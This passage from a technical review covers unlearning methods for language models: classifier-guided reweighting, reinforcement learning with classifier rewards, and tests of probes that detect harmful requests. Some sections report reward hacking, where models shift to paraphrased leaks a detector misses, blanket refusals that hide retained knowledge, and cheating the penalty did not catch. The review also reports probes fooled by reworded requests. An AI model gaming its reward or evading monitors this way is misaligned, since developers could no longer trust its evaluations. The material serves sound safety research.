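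The proportions in the training sample matter. Developers often train on the whole forget set and a similar amount of retain text, which makes forget text look far more common than it is. If the forget share in the sample is $\mu$ and the classifier trained on it gives $f_\mu$, the correct factor is

$$\frac{p_r(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{\mu f_\mu(x)}{(\mu-\gamma)f_\mu(x)+\gamma(1-\mu)}$$

If the classifier is trained on a balanced sample but the concept makes up a thousandth of the real data, a text that the classifier considers only 10 percent likely to be retain text gets a corrected factor of 0.99, so its probability hardly changes. Such a text is nine times as likely in the forget data as in the retain data, but the retain data is so much larger that most such texts still come from it. The uncorrected factor of 0.1 would suppress them tenfold. Block and colleagues assume that a developer knows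 $\gamma$ from the original training, but for a broad concept, nobody has a list of the texts to count. A developer who fears bioweapons may also want the stronger suppression of the uncorrected factor anyway.

### Why a good classifier can still leak

No trained classifier matches $f^*$ exactly. Let $\delta$ be its excess risk, the amount by which its average cross-entropy exceeds that of the ideal classifier. Block and colleagues ask how far the reweighted distribution $\hat p_r$ can then be from $p_r$, and they measure the distance in two ways. The retain error is the KL divergence from $p_r$ to $\hat p_r$, which mainly depends on texts that are common in the retain data. For it they prove

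$$\mathrm{KL}(p_r\,\|\,\hat p_r)\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The proof shows that the excess risk is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the retain error plus $\gamma$ times a corresponding divergence for the forget data. The second term cannot be negative, so the retain error is at most the excess risk divided by $1-\gamma$. With 5 percent forget data ($\gamma = 0.05$) and an excess risk of 0.001, this bound is about 0.00105.

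The forget error compares the same two distributions on texts that are common in the forget data:

$$\mathcal{E}_f=\int p_f(x)\,\lvert p_r(x)-\hat p_r(x)\rvert\,dx\;\le\;\lVert p_f\rVert_\infty\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}}$$

The norm $\lVert p_f\rVert_\infty$ is the peak value of the forget distribution. It is higher when the distribution is concentrated on a few memorised texts than when it is spread over many. If the peak is high enough, the bound is useless however small $\delta$ is.

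A second theorem rules out a better bound that ignores the peak. It assumes that the two kinds of text do not overlap and that the forget distribution is flat. The classifier in the proof is perfect on retain text but gives forget text a small factor $\epsilon$ where the ideal factor is zero. Its forget error is at least

$$\lVert p_f\rVert_\infty\cdot\frac{\gamma\,(1-e^{-\delta/\gamma})}{1-\gamma\,e^{-\delta/\gamma}}$$

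which for small $\delta$ is about $\lVert p_f\rVert_\infty\,\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With the same numbers as above, $\epsilon$ is 0.02, and the model still produces forget text 0.1 percent of the time, down from 5 percent. That share is the same for any peak. If the forget data consists of a million different texts, each one is now vanishingly rare. If it is a single password, the password comes out about once in a thousand samples. The forget error is about 0.001 when the peak height is 1 and about 1 when it is 1,000.

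These theorems concern continuous quantities, whose density at a point can be arbitrarily high. The probability of a text cannot exceed 1, so the peak cannot inflate the bound in the same way for a language model. A similar problem arises when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because dividing by $1-\gamma$ magnifies small errors in the classifier. This happens after a question about a forgotten author, when nearly all of the model's probability comes from the forget data, even if that data is only 5 percent of the whole.

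For example, suppose the base model gives a memorised token a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01, and the classifier gives them factors of 0.05 and 0.95, close to the ideal values of 0 and 1. The products are 0.0495 and 0.0095, so after rescaling, the memorised token still has a probability of 0.84. To lower it to 0.5, the classifier would have to give factors of 0.01 and 0.99.

### Flattening the base model first

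The solution in Temper-Then-Tilt is to make the base model less confident before applying the classifier. Raising its probabilities to the power $1/T$, with a temperature $T$ above 1, brings them closer together. This is called tempering:

$$\hat p_r^{(T)}(i\mid x)\propto p(i\mid x)^{1/T}\,\hat f(x,i)$$

At $T=2$, the probabilities in the example become their square roots, 0.995 and 0.1. Multiplying by the same factors gives 0.050 and 0.095, so the memorised token's probability falls to 0.34 after normalising. It falls to 0.25 at $T=2.5$ and 0.20 at $T=3$.

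Tempering amounts to using the classifier at guidance strength $T$ and then flattening the result, because $p^{1/T}f=(p\,f^{T})^{1/T}$. In the example, a strength of 2 without flattening would leave the memorised token at 0.22, compared with 0.34 from tempering. Flattening does not change the order of the tokens, so a model that always picks the most likely token writes the same text with or without it. Block and colleagues argue that raising the classifier to a power cannot remove the dependence on the peak, because at best it lowers the excess risk, which the peak still multiplies.

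With tempering, their bound on the forget error becomes

$$\mathcal{E}_f\le\left(1-\tfrac1T\right)B+O\!\left(\lVert p_f\rVert_\infty^{1/T}\,\delta^{1/2k}\right)$$

where $k$ is at least $T$. At $T=2$, a peak of 10,000 counts only as 100. In exchange, the bound shrinks more slowly as the classifier improves. With $\delta=0.0001$ and $k=2$, and leaving out the constants, it goes from $10{,}000\times0.01=100$ without tempering to $100\times0.1=10$ with it. For a peak of 10, the same calculation gives 0.1 without tempering and 0.3 with it, so tempering pays only when the peak is high. The term $B$ is a bias that would remain even with a perfect classifier. It is small when the two kinds of data hardly overlap, and it is another reason not to raise $T$ too far.

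Tempering also adds a bias to the bound on the retain error. The bias vanishes at $T=1$ and is largest when the retained distribution is concentrated, as it is for facts with one right answer. Suppose the base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 after a question about the capital of France and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over a hundred tokens. If the classifier treats all these tokens alike, the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.50 at $T=2$ and 0.28 at $T=2.5$. "Paris" is still by far the most likely token, but sampling would often produce a different one.

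Block and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data, where both distributions were bell curves and the forget share was 10 percent. When the forget curve was extremely narrow, the forget error fell steadily as $T$ rose to 3. For a moderately narrow curve, it fell and then rose, and for a curve as wide as the retain curve, $T=1$ was best. More training data, like a wider curve, made tempering less useful, and with 400 examples the classifier was good enough that tempering no longer helped. The retain error rose with $T$ in every case.

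### Results on TOFU

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The figures for the older methods come from the runs reported earlier for gradient ascent and related methods. The table adds two baselines. One trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. The other, UnDIAL, lowers the logit of the original next token by a fixed amount and trains the model to match the result. All values are averages over five runs, and training times are in seconds for the 5 percent test.

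| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Answer overlap, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Answer overlap, 10% | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temper-Then-Tilt | 0.914 | 0.900 | 0.671 | 0.899 | 5 or 216 |
| NPO | 0.793 | 0.713 | 0.185 | 0.521 | 1,270 |
| SimNPO | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.536 | 0.840 | 456 |
| "I don't know" | 0.535 | 0.669 | 0.020 | 0.413 | 837 |
| Logit difference | 0.169 | 0.944 | 0.012 | 0.944 | 64 |
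| UnDIAL | 0.016 | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.927 | 241 |

Temper-Then-Tilt has the best forget quality in both tests and keeps most of the original overlap of 0.948. It is also more consistent than SimNPO, with forget quality ranging from 0.32 to 0.76 across the five runs of the 10 percent test. The shorter training time assumes that the base model's activations are already stored. The longer time includes recomputing them in each of 100 passes, which takes about two seconds per pass, so computing them once and then training the classifier should take about seven seconds in total.

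Logit difference does far worse here than in Ji and colleagues' tests, where its forget quality was 0.73 and 0.48. The base model is different, and the loss that Block and colleagues describe uses the original forget and retain sets without the paraphrases and wrong answers that Ji and colleagues added and found essential. This is therefore probably not a fair test of their method.

Changing only the temperature, with the other settings tuned again each time, gave these averages:

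| Temperature | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Answer overlap, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.936 |
| 1.5 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.934 |
| 2.0 | 0.586 | 0.191 | 0.905 |
| 2.5 | 0.914 | 0.671 | 0.900 |
| 3.0 | 0.458 | 0.576 | 0.902 |

Without tempering, the classifier fails completely on this measure. Block and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but tempering alone might also explain the result. Forget quality depends on the truth ratio of wrong to right answers, and tempering changes that ratio by flattening the probabilities. Taking square roots, for example, would move a ratio of 0.25 to 0.5, apart from the effects of rescaling. A model that has never seen an author also has a ratio closer to 1, so flattening alone could make a model look as if it had never seen the author. Every row of the table includes the classifier, so a run at $T=2.5$ with a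 constant factor in its place is needed to show how much of the forgetting it causes.

The answer overlap also does not reflect the harm from tempering, because the model always picked the most likely token in these tests and flattening could not change its answers. But on questions about retained authors, the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for length, fell from 0.991 to 0.415 in the 5 percent test. If every token of a ten-token answer had a probability of 0.415, random sampling would reproduce the answer about once in 7,000 attempts. Sampling at a lower temperature would repair this. A temperature of $1/T$ cancels the flattening and leaves $p\,f^{T}$, an ordinary tilt with a guidance strength of $T$.

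### Reading the model's own features

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts are fully external classifiers because their scorers have their own weights. Temper-Then-Tilt falls between these and ELM's implicit classifier. Labelled texts define its classes, as they do for an external classifier, but its small layer takes only the base model's activations as input. If the model represents a dangerous protocol and a harmless one in the same way, the layer cannot separate them, however it is trained. A layer trained on Llama 3.1's activations also would not work on another model's, whereas a FUDGE classifier works with any model that divides text into the same tokens. ULD's assistant is a similar hybrid, since it reuses the base model's first layers, but its adapter can change what those layers compute.

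All of these methods leave the base model's weights unchanged, which protects its other abilities from the side effects of fine-tuning. Like self-debiasing, they act only during generation, so they suit a company that runs the model on its own servers better than one that publishes the weights.

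## Classifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use a separate classifier's score to change the model's weights instead of reweighting tokens during generation. The model writes a text, the classifier scores it, and a training step makes the model less likely to write low-scoring text. The developer needs a way to score answers but doesn't have to supply correct answers.

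### The distribution that training aims for

Let $q$ be the model in training and $r(x)$ the reward for a finished text $x$. Maximising the average reward alone moves all the probability to the text or texts with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse happens even with a perfect reward. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model, with weight $\beta$:

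$$J(q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$$

Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*),\qquad p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities of $p^*$ sum to one and does not depend on $q$. The last divergence is zero when $q$ equals $p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof.

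Now let the reward be $\log f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the classifier's probability that the text is free of the concept. Then $e^{r/\beta}$ is $f(x)^{1/\beta}$, and the optimum is a tilted distribution with guidance strength

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\beta}$$

Suppose the three tokens of the earlier example are complete answers, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The classifier gives the technical term a 0.1 probability of being free of the concept and the other two 0.9. The technical term's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.33 at $\beta=2$, 0.14 at $\beta=1$ and 0.02 at $\beta=0.5$. A larger $\beta$ means weaker unlearning here, whereas in *TILDE* $\beta$ was the unlearning strength itself. At $\beta=1$, the ideal classifier that Block and colleagues define would recover the retained distribution exactly.

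The implicit classifier can also supply the reward. If $r(x)=\log p(x\mid c_+)-\log p(x\mid c_-)$, the optimum is ELM's formula applied to whole texts, whereas ELM trains on a token-by-token version.

Most recent methods use a reward between 0 and 1 instead of a logarithm. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez, 2026) sets $\beta$ to 0.04. The formula then multiplies the probability of a text with reward 1 by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, relative to a text with reward 0, so the target is practically the base model with the unwanted texts removed.

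### When training reaches it

The derivation allows $q$ to be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some of them. When the network can't match the target, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ penalises generating texts that the target excludes far more than omitting texts that it contains. ELM's matching loss uses the opposite order, so reinforcement learning is more likely than ELM to lose variety.

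The gradient also comes only from texts that the model writes:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\left(r(x)-\beta\log\frac{q(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right)\nabla\log q(x)\right]$$

An answer that is never sampled gets neither reinforcement nor a penalty, however excellent or dangerous it is. The reward must also be finite. If the classifier gives a text a probability of zero, the logarithm of that probability is minus infinity, so the developer has to set a lower limit.

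Many implementations change the reward as well. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the recent unlearning papers use, samples several answers to each question and replaces each reward with an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Subtracting the mean is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation gives the reward more weight on some questions than on others, so no single $\eta$ corresponds to $\beta$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the division doubles the reward when half the answers succeed and multiplies it by about ten when one in a hundred does.

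Finally, the relation $\eta=1/\beta$ requires training to converge, and developers often stop before that. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the base. The relation therefore describes the goal of training better than the outcome of a typical run.

### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, showed early on that a classifier's scores could drive this kind of training without most of the machinery of reinforcement learning. Their method repeats a short cycle:

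1. Sample continuations of the training prompts, score each with the classifier and store them in a pool.
2. Sort the pool by score and divide it into equal bands, each with its own label token.
3. Fine-tune the model on texts from every band, with the band's label in front, and penalise divergence from the base model.
4. Sample new continuations under the label of the best band, add them to the pool and start again.

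For users, the model generates text under the best label. The labels work like ELM's pair of prompts, except that the model learns their meaning during training. Quark penalizes the KL divergence from the base model to the trained one, the reverse of the direction in the derivation above, so $\eta=1/\beta$ does not apply to Quark.

In the toxicity experiment, Lu and colleagues trained GPT2-large on 85,000 prompts with five bands. The reward came from Perspective API, a Google service that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless-looking test prompts and counted how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. They repeated the test with story-writing prompts from a different dataset. The table includes GeDi and DExperts, two of the methods that reweight tokens during generation, and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

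| Method | Toxic at least once, % | Perplexity | Toxic at least once, story prompts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-large | 52.0 | 11.3 | 61.0 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8 | 32.4 | 15.6 |
| PPO | 4.4 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| Quark | 3.5 | 12.5 | 1.8 |

Perspective API supplied both the reward and the test scores, which favours Quark and PPO. Human raters saw a smaller effect, judging Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21 percent of pairs and more toxic in 7 percent. When they compared Quark with PPO on the original kind of prompt, they judged each method's text less toxic in 12 percent of pairs.

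Training on the best band alone cut the toxicity figure to 1.4 percent on validation prompts, compared with 3.5 percent for the full method. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43, which looks like the start of the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. New samples also lowered the toxicity figure, which was 18.3 percent when the original model supplied all the samples.

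Quark also trains the model to write the worst band's text when given that band's label, so it ties behaviour to labels rather than erasing it. Lu and colleagues suggest deleting those label tokens before releasing a model.

### Rewarding silence, refusal or a harmless answer

Recent work on factual knowledge mostly uses RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known subjects, many of them famous people. It contains fill-in-the-blank, direct and adversarially worded questions. The score is based on how much of the correct answer appears in the model's output.

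*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2026) introduces PURGE, a method that rewards a model for avoiding a list of terms. To build the list, PURGE collects the model's answers to questions about a person and has GPT-4 extract the names and concepts that describe the person. After a manual check, 50 terms remain. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains none of them and 0 otherwise, so a refusal, a change of subject and nonsense all get the same reward.

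On the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-Mini, PURGE reduced overlap with the correct answers from 48.3 to 42.8 percent on fill-in questions, from 52.3 to 42.2 on direct ones and from 60.1 to 48.1 on adversarial ones. NPO reached 29.6, 25.7 and 36.9, but it used 22 times as much forget-set text and lost more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The PURGE paper reports a KL divergence of about 0.05 from the original model. By a standard inequality, that limits the change in any average score between 0 and 1 to $\sqrt{0.05/2}$, or 16 points. The paper presents this limit as a guarantee for other abilities, but it also applies to forgetting on questions where the divergence is that small.

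*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) rewards refusal, using simple text matching to score the model's answers. On a question about Stephen King, the model earns half the reward for matching a refusal template and half for naming him, which shows that it has recognised the subject. Training also includes boundary questions, in which GPT-4o-mini has replaced King with someone the model may discuss, such as J.K. Rowling. On these questions, the model is rewarded for not refusing and for staying close to the original model's answer.

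With Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GRPO, RULE lowered word overlap with the correct answers from 76.9 to 27.7 percent on questions about the people to be forgotten. SimNPO, the strongest of the older methods on this measure, reached 40.1 percent. On neighbouring knowledge, overlap fell from 87.6 to 73.7 percent with RULE and to 76.5 percent with SimNPO. A refusal shares almost no words with the correct answer, so these figures don't show whether a model has lost a fact or is declining to state it.

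Balbastre and colleagues compare four rewards, including one for harmless answers, on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For the harmless-answer reward, a detector first gives every refusal 0. A small commercial language model then scores the remaining answers with a rubric, giving 0 for a leak, 0.6 for a useful answer on an unrelated subject, and 1 for a useful answer about the broader topic. Of the other three rewards, one uses PURGE's word lists, another combines those lists with extra reward for not refusing, and the third uses the detector's probability that the answer is a refusal.

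All the models in the table first had some supervised training on answers about broader topics. A different language model then graded their answers to questions not used in any of the training. The figures are median percentages over ten people.

| Reward | Useful on the broader topic, 1.5B | Leaks, 1.5B | Refuses or avoids, 1.5B | Useful on the broader topic, 7B | Leaks, 7B | Refuses or avoids, 7B |
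|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1.7 | 0.8 | 99.2 | 95.8 | 50.0 | 18.3 |
| Word list, no refusals | 97.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 97.5 | 36.7 | 45.8 |
| Rubric | 99.2 | 3.3 | 60.8 | 98.3 | 1.7 | 77.5 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 95.0 |

An answer can count in several columns. The refusal column includes answers that avoid the person and discuss something else, which the rubric rewards.

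### When the classifier misses a leak

Suppose 90 percent of a model's answers leak a fact in words that the classifier recognises, 5 percent leak it in a paraphrase that the classifier misses, and 5 percent are harmless. The classifier gives the recognised leaks a probability of 0.05 of being free of the concept and everything else 0.95. At the optimum for $\beta=1$, 32 percent of answers are recognised leaks, 34 percent are paraphrased leaks and 34 percent are harmless. As $\beta$ falls, the recognised leaks disappear and the other two approach 50 percent each. Paraphrased leaks therefore become up to ten times as common as they were originally, and lowering $\beta$ further does not remove them. If the classifier gave the paraphrases 0.97 instead, they would reach 63 percent at $\beta=0.04$.

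*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found the same pattern outside unlearning, in tasks where a model could earn reward by cheating and a detector caught only some kinds of cheating. When training penalised the cheating it caught, the models converged on a high rate of the kinds it missed.

With the word-list reward, half of the 7B model's answers in the table still leak, because a list cannot cover every alias or paraphrase. When a reward for not refusing was added, some models without the supervised training wrote general statements about AI policy, which the refusal detector did not flag but the independent grader classified as refusals or avoidance. Under the refusal reward, some 7B models produced short fragments related to the person, which the detector wrongly classified as refusals.

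Vision-language models can also exploit a reward. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) rewarded a model for describing faces in general terms. When trained with GRPO alone, the model named a politician, said the name was wrong and kept re-examining the picture. Adding supervised training on refusals before the reinforcement learning reduced this behaviour.

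A better scorer is the most direct remedy. The PURGE paper suggests rewards that compare meanings instead of words but does not test them. The rubric comes closer to such a test. The 7B model leaked in 1.7 percent of its answers with the rubric, compared with 50 percent with the word list. A separate grader produced these figures, so the model cannot have achieved them merely by exploiting the scorer it was trained against. But the grader and the scorer were both language models and may make the same mistakes. The grading also used only each model's most likely answer, and Balbastre and colleagues warn that random sampling might still produce a leak.

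### When refusal replaces forgetting

A refusal contains none of the listed words, so it reliably scores 1 under the word-list reward. The 1.5B model trained with this reward refused or avoided 99.2 percent of questions. RWKU scores do not reveal this problem. With the refusal reward, the 3B model refused almost everything, and its overlap with the correct answers fell by 26 points. With the word list and an extra reward for not refusing, it usually gave useful answers on the broader topic, but overlap fell by a similar 22 points.

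RULE's boundary questions are meant to keep refusal from spreading, and an ablation supports their use. When Zhang and colleagues replaced them with questions about other people from the benchmark's forget set, overlap on neighbouring knowledge was 23.6 percent instead of 73.7. *ASRU* (2026) applies the same method to models that handle images. It first alters a model's activations to make it refuse, then uses boundary examples to reduce the needless refusals that result.

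Boundary questions limit where the model refuses, but they still teach it to refuse questions about the target. The rubric rewards a different response to those questions, and in Balbastre and colleagues' tests it was the only reward that combined useful answers with few leaks at every model size. But a model that talks about horror fiction when asked about Stephen King may still retain all its information about him.

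### When the samples contain nothing to learn from

GRPO learns from differences between answers to the same question. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. If a model gives a rewarded answer once in a hundred attempts, a group of eight has a 7.7 percent chance of containing one, and a group of 32 has a 27 percent chance. In pilot runs on the 3B and 7B models, Balbastre and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 16 and 32, and the models still did not learn.

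Supervised training before the reinforcement learning is the best-supported remedy. Without it, training with the rubric reward succeeded for five of the ten people on the 0.5B model, two on the 1.5B model, one on the 3B model and none on the 7B model, whereas with it, training succeeded consistently at every size. The supervised stage alone was not enough, since it left leaks in 55 to 98 percent of answers. RULE also begins by fine-tuning the model on refusals. Without that stage, overlap on the forgotten people fell only from 76.9 to 71.4 percent. *Replay What Matters* (2026) likewise starts with supervised training on refusals, using the most direct questions and incomplete sentences about the subject, then uses reinforcement learning to extend the refusals to paraphrases.

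This preparation changes the target, because RULE measures its penalty from the refusal-tuned model, and that model replaces $p_{\text{base}}$ in the formula for the optimum. Balbastre and colleagues do the same with their prepared models. The people who wrote the supervised answers thus chose part of the final behaviour.

A graded reward can also help, since it distinguishes an answer with two forbidden terms from one with ten. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, replaced PURGE's 0 or 1 with $e^{-n/\tau}$, where $n$ counts the forbidden terms and $\tau$ sets how quickly the reward falls. They also tried weighting each term by how closely it relates to the person to be forgotten. Training with these rewards reached a similar level of forgetting up to three times faster. After 1,500 steps, though, overlap on direct questions was 38.2 percent with the exponential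 reward and 36.5 percent with the original one, so the benefit was speed. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) objects to scoring whole answers, because every token then gets the same credit or blame whether or not it carries the knowledge.

The opposite difficulty arises when dangerous text is rare in the samples, because training cannot reduce the probability of text that is never sampled. If a model writes such text once in 10,000 answers, 1,000 questions with eight answers each will probably produce one example or none. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second model to steer sampling towards low-reward text, then lowers the probability of the text sampled this way. In a proof of concept, this gave a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs than other reinforcement-learning methods.

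PURGE and RULE mostly avoid the difficulty by training on direct questions about the target. For a broad subject such as virology, someone has to write questions that bring out each part of the dangerous knowledge. If no question elicits a particular technique, the model will remain about as likely to produce it as before, unless the training happens to generalise to it.

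## The model's own judgement compared with a separate classifier

The factor that lowers a token's probability can come from the model's own response to a pair of prompts or from a classifier trained on labelled text. ELM trains the model's weights to match the reweighted probabilities, while Temper-Then-Tilt and DExperts apply the reweighting during generation. But a developer could also train an adapter to match probabilities reweighted by a classifier, or apply ELM's formula during generation, so the differences between the published methods don't all come from the source of the factor.

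### One token under each signal

In the three-token example, the base model assigns probability 0.6 to a technical term, 0.3 to an ordinary word and 0.1 to an expression of doubt. Suppose an external classifier puts the probability that each continuation is free of the concept at 0.05, 0.9 and 0.95, respectively. Multiplying each token's two probabilities gives 0.03, 0.27 and 0.095, which become 0.08, 0.68 and 0.24 when rescaled to sum to 1. ELM's prompts gave 0.09, 0.57 and 0.34 at η = 1.

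Both targets have a KL divergence of 0.62 from the base model, but they replace the technical term differently. The classifier multiplies the two harmless tokens by nearly the same factor, so the ordinary word remains almost three times as likely as doubt. The prompts also give more weight to whatever a novice tends to write, which lowers the ratio to 1.7.

If the technical term is unlike anything in the classifier's training texts and the classifier rates it 0.6, the term keeps a probability of 0.50. The prompts can fail about as badly if the model cannot imitate a novice. In the earlier example of this, the term kept a probability of 0.47.

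| Source of the factor | Technical term | Ordinary word | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Classifier recognises the term | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Classifier misses the term | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Novice prompt works | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Novice prompt fails | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

Stronger guidance can make up for either failure, but the side effects differ. Raising the classifier's factors to the power 7 lowers the missed term's probability to 0.07 and keeps the ordinary word most likely, at 0.62, but it suppresses any harmless term that the classifier wrongly rates 0.6 just as much. With the failed novice prompt, η = 5 lowers the term's probability to 0.06 and raises that of doubt to 0.67, so the model would hedge most of the time. The classifier's mistake is limited to terms unlike its training examples, whereas a model that cannot imitate a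 novice may give weak factors for everything it has learned well about the subject.

### Who draws the boundary

A prompt defines the concept in a few words, and a developer can rewrite it in a minute. But how the model applies those words depends on what it has learned to associate with them. A developer can't tell from the phrase "expert in bioweapons" how the model will treat a paper on weakening a virus for a vaccine. A specialist can decide such cases one at a time by labelling examples for a classifier.

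Using prompts saves less data than it seems to, because ELM still needs a forget set and a retain set, and a developer could train a classifier on that labelled data. Block and colleagues needed only 200 question-and-answer pairs in the forget set for their 5 percent test on TOFU.

ELM doesn't need accurate labels. If the forget set includes a harmless passage, ELM's prompts may have little effect on it, while a classifier learns to mark similar text for suppression. A classifier can also learn to detect style instead of hazard, as a badly matched pair of prompts can, for instance if the forget set consists of journal articles and the retain set of encyclopaedia entries.

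The labels used to train a separate classifier often come from a language model. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained classifiers to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples. When prompted directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words, so the researchers had it invent situations first and then write the messages. They also removed examples dominated by a few giveaway words. A classifier trained this way is separate from the model it monitors, but it partly copies another model's judgement.

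### Measuring errors before use

A developer can test either signal on labelled passages kept out of training. For the prompts, a passage's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its two prompted probabilities, and the test measures how often expert passages score higher than harmless ones. Scoring each passage takes two runs of the model. With 200 expert passages, a measured miss rate of 10 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about four percentage points. Gandikota and colleagues report no such test for ELM.

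A trained classifier's test result also gives an upper limit on the damage to retained text. Block and colleagues' bound uses the classifier's excess risk, which a developer can't observe because it depends on the ideal classifier's loss. The ideal classifier's loss is never negative, so the excess risk is at most the trained classifier's average loss on new data. If that average loss is 0.02 and forget data makes up 5 percent of the whole, the retain error is at most about 0.021 without tempering. This assumes that the test data has the same mix of forget and retain text as the original training data and that the base model has learned that mix perfectly. Even then, memorised forget data can leak.

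A model that classifies whole passages well may still produce factors too weak to be useful for single tokens. Suppose every token in a 175-token expert passage is 5 percent more likely under the expert prompt than under the novice prompt. The whole passage is then about 5,000 times more likely under the expert prompt, so the model classifies such passages almost perfectly. Yet at η = 1, the formula reduces each token's weight by only about 5 percent. A test should therefore also measure how much the factors change the probabilities of the tokens that carry the knowledge.

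### Cost, auditing and replacement

The prompts need no training, but using them during generation takes two extra runs of the model per token. Temper-Then-Tilt's classifier adds about 0.03 percent to the computation of one run. In Block and colleagues' version of unlearning by logit difference, the assistant model has 42 million trainable parameters and uses the first 16 of the base model's 32 layers, so it adds roughly half a run per token. Training an adapter to match the target removes these differences for users.

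Auditors can read a prompt in seconds, but the model's judgement also depends on billions of weights and may change whenever the developer updates them. A classifier with its own weights does not change when the model is updated, and the developer can test or replace it separately. But a classifier that reads the model's activations needs new tests after an update, and probably new training. Auditors can inspect its labels, but these do not show which features it has learned.

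### Direct comparisons

Neither the ELM paper nor the Temper-Then-Tilt paper tests the other's signal. The closest comparison in unlearning is the Harry Potter experiment, where ELM removed more knowledge than the Who's Harry Potter method, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the gap to be strong evidence about their signals. The detoxification results do not provide a direct comparison either, because Schick and colleagues tested self-debiasing with different prompts and a different measure from those used for GeDi and DExperts.

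Researchers have directly compared models' own judgement with separate classifiers for detecting harmful requests. The classifiers are usually probes, which are small and trained on a model's activations, like the classifier in Temper-Then-Tilt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on one set of harmful requests and one set of ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98 percent accurate on new examples from the same sets, but on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, their accuracy was between 2.0 and 43.4 percent for three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. When asked directly whether each request was safe, the same models were right 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the time.

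The probes had mostly learned the form of the requests. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content and kept the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless requests. Rewording them to remove the typical phrasing raised accuracy to between 83 and 100 percent. A simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes on familiar data. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues do not report how the prompted models handled the altered requests or the questions with alarming words.

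Accuracy can also make a probe look worse than it is, because a probe may rank requests correctly but have its threshold in the wrong place. A misplaced threshold would still matter for unlearning. If unfamiliar text raised all three of the classifier's logits in the example by 3, its factors would become 0.51, 0.99 and nearly 1, and the technical term would keep a probability of 0.44. A developer could subtract the shift, but would need labelled examples of the new kind of text to measure it.

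More varied training data seems to help. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six different datasets. The probes' mean AUROC, the chance that a high-stakes conversation scores above a low-stakes one, was over 0.91. Large prompted models still did best. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent on low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43 percent of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55 percent.

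The probes improved markedly after further training on 32 examples from the setting where they would be used, and with more examples they outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. They may have had some advantage because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data. The researchers did not give the competing fine-tuned language models the same extra training.

Like ELM's classifier, this experiment's prompted classifier compares probabilities instead of reading a generated answer. It uses the probabilities of two fixed replies, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. This measures how likely a label is after the text, whereas ELM measures how likely the text is after a label, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other. The prompt's wording also mattered, especially for smaller models, and the researchers chose among four templates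 for each model.

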